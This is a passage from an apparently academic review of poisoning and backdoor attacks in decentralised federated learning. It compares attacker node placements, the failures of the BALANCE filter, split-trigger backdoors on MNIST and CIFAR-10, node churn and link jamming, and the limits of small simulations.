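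The reported 679% improvement over the next best placement is less impressive than it sounds, because it compares accuracy losses summed over all rounds with only two attackers among 25 nodes, where the next best placement may have reduced accuracy very little. Piaseczny and colleagues also argue theoretically against choosing central nodes, but their argument assumes that all nodes have the same number of neighbours. In a connected graph of this kind, every node has the same eigenvector centrality, so the argument cannot explain why one placement is better than another.

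### Filters that work in one placement and fail in another

Moving the attackers can also change which models a filter accepts. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated tests of BALANCE, which accepts only models close to a node's own. They kept the same 20-node graphs and moved only the four compromised nodes. On a random graph, the backdoor's success rate rose from 39.2% with the original placement to 99.8% with the best-scoring one. On a ring, it rose from 16.0% to 82.4%.

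On the ring, distance is the likely reason. When four attackers are spaced evenly around a ring of 20, every honest node is within two steps of an attacker. If the attackers were side by side, some honest nodes would be eight steps from the nearest one. On the random graph, unequal weights may also contribute, because BALANCE takes a plain average of the models a node accepts.

The settings were much looser than BALANCE's defaults. Nodes initially accepted models whose distance from their own was up to 150% of their own model's length, instead of 30%, and gave their own model a weight of one quarter instead of one half. Both placements used these settings, so the effect of position is real, but the test does not show that BALANCE would fail as badly with its defaults.

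When training was extended to 300 rounds, with attackers sending shifted models under BALANCE, the accuracy gap between the two placements kept growing. Gabrielli and Tolomei list seven earlier studies of attacks and defences, none of which searched for the most harmful placement. Most chose attackers at random or in some fixed arrangement, so their results may be too optimistic.

### The network's average and the nodes near the poison

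Two networks can have the same average accuracy even if one contains several badly damaged nodes. Peng and colleagues test the average of all the honest nodes' models, which no node uses unless they all agree. Pham and colleagues, Piaseczny and colleagues, and Gabrielli and Tolomei measure each honest node's performance and average the results. Only the second method counts damage confined to a few nodes, and even then the average can hide it.

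To measure agreement, Peng and colleagues use the consensus error, the largest squared distance between any honest node's model and the honest mean:

max ‖x_i − x̄‖², over all honest nodes i

In the star with a poisoned leaf and a step size of 0.1, the honest mean is −0.75 and the node with target 10 is at 1.57, so the consensus error is about 5.4. With suitably small steps, this error shrinks towards zero as training gets longer. Distances between parameters do not directly measure differences in predictions, so some studies also compare the nodes' accuracies. In the vehicle network without an attack, exchanging models reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 7.3 to 2.8 percentage points.

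Poisoning harms some nodes more than others, as the figures for the worst vehicle show. In the test with false 9s at 45 nodes, Sabella and colleagues found that nodes with at least one clean neighbour recognised 4s better than the network average. The difference remained after 500 rounds, so the nodes had not converged to a single model.

The textbook *Federated Learning* (2025) notes that poison can reach every node of a connected network in a number of steps proportional to the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two nodes. On a ring of 40 nodes, the diameter is 20. The effect may be very weak by the time it reaches distant nodes, as in the mislabelled-shark experiment described earlier.

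This weakening matters when attackers divide a backdoor among themselves. In the DBA-DFL experiments, Liu and colleagues compromised 10 of 40 nodes on rings, grids and rings of tightly knit groups, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one version, each attacker's data contained only a piece of the trigger. In earlier work where a server averaged all the models, splitting the trigger this way was more effective than giving every attacker the whole trigger. Without a server, the split trigger was less effective, and its success fell sharply when the attackers were unevenly spread. The researchers attribute this to pieces of the trigger failing to reach distant nodes.

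On a ring with ordinary decentralised training, the backdoor succeeded on 71% of triggered images when the trigger was divided among the attackers and 76% when it was used whole. The rate rose to 83% when the trigger was divided so that each group of nearby attackers held all the pieces between them. Two defences designed for networks with a server reduced the 71% and 76% rates to between 65% and 69%, but the 83% rate only to about 80%. The comparison does not include accuracy on clean images, so it cannot be used to judge how noticeable these attacks would be.

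### When nodes and links come and go

Phones and vehicles are often offline, so Pham and colleagues repeated their tests with each node having a 20% chance of being online in any round. Training was slower, but the final results were mostly close to those with every node always online. Networks that exchanged whole models resisted the attack better than they had with every node online.

This is probably because poisoned and honest nodes were offline equally often, which leaves their relative weights unchanged. An attacker could instead keep its nodes online all the time. If 30% of nodes were poisoned and each made five times as many updates as an honest node, they would make 68% of all updates. Pham and colleagues planned to test this case but had not yet done so.

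They also varied the number of poisoned nodes on the graph with large hubs, using 150 nodes in total. Five poisoned nodes had almost no effect, even at the hubs. Forty at random positions did slightly more harm than 20 at the hubs, so doubling the number roughly made up for not placing them at the hubs.

Piaseczny and colleagues let nodes and links fail permanently after the attacker had chosen its positions. On graphs based on physical distance, accuracy under their fourth placement rose from 21.9% with few failures to 27.6% with many. On scale-free graphs, random placement did the most final damage in all but the mildest setting. Those graphs were sparse, so a few failures could split them and cut attackers off from much of the network.

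Lost connections can also hurt honest nodes. When Demir and colleagues jammed every link in the vehicle network, average accuracy fell to that of vehicles training alone. But jamming sometimes limited the harm from false labels. When they poisoned 47 vehicles from the largest connected groups, average accuracy was 61.0%. Jamming those vehicles too raised it to 63.4%.

### Small simulations and similar data

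All these results come from simulations of networks with 10 to 150 nodes. Most of the data were small images. Exceptions include the vehicle messages and a standard collection of English text, which Taherpour and Wang used in a test with up to 100 nodes. That test evaluates a defence against misbehaving nodes and does not compare node positions.

Most placement tests also gave every node similar data. Piaseczny and colleagues found smaller differences between placements when each node held data from only three classes, though they caution that these results varied and need more trials. When the data differs greatly between nodes, the position of the honest nodes should matter too, as it did in the earlier tests on a line.

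Experiments with the strongest placements usually assume that the attacker knows the whole graph. Syros and colleagues found that attackers who saw 20% of the nodes could successfully plant a backdoor, but these attackers also enlarged the updates they sent. An attacker who can only falsify records at nodes they already control may have no choice of position.
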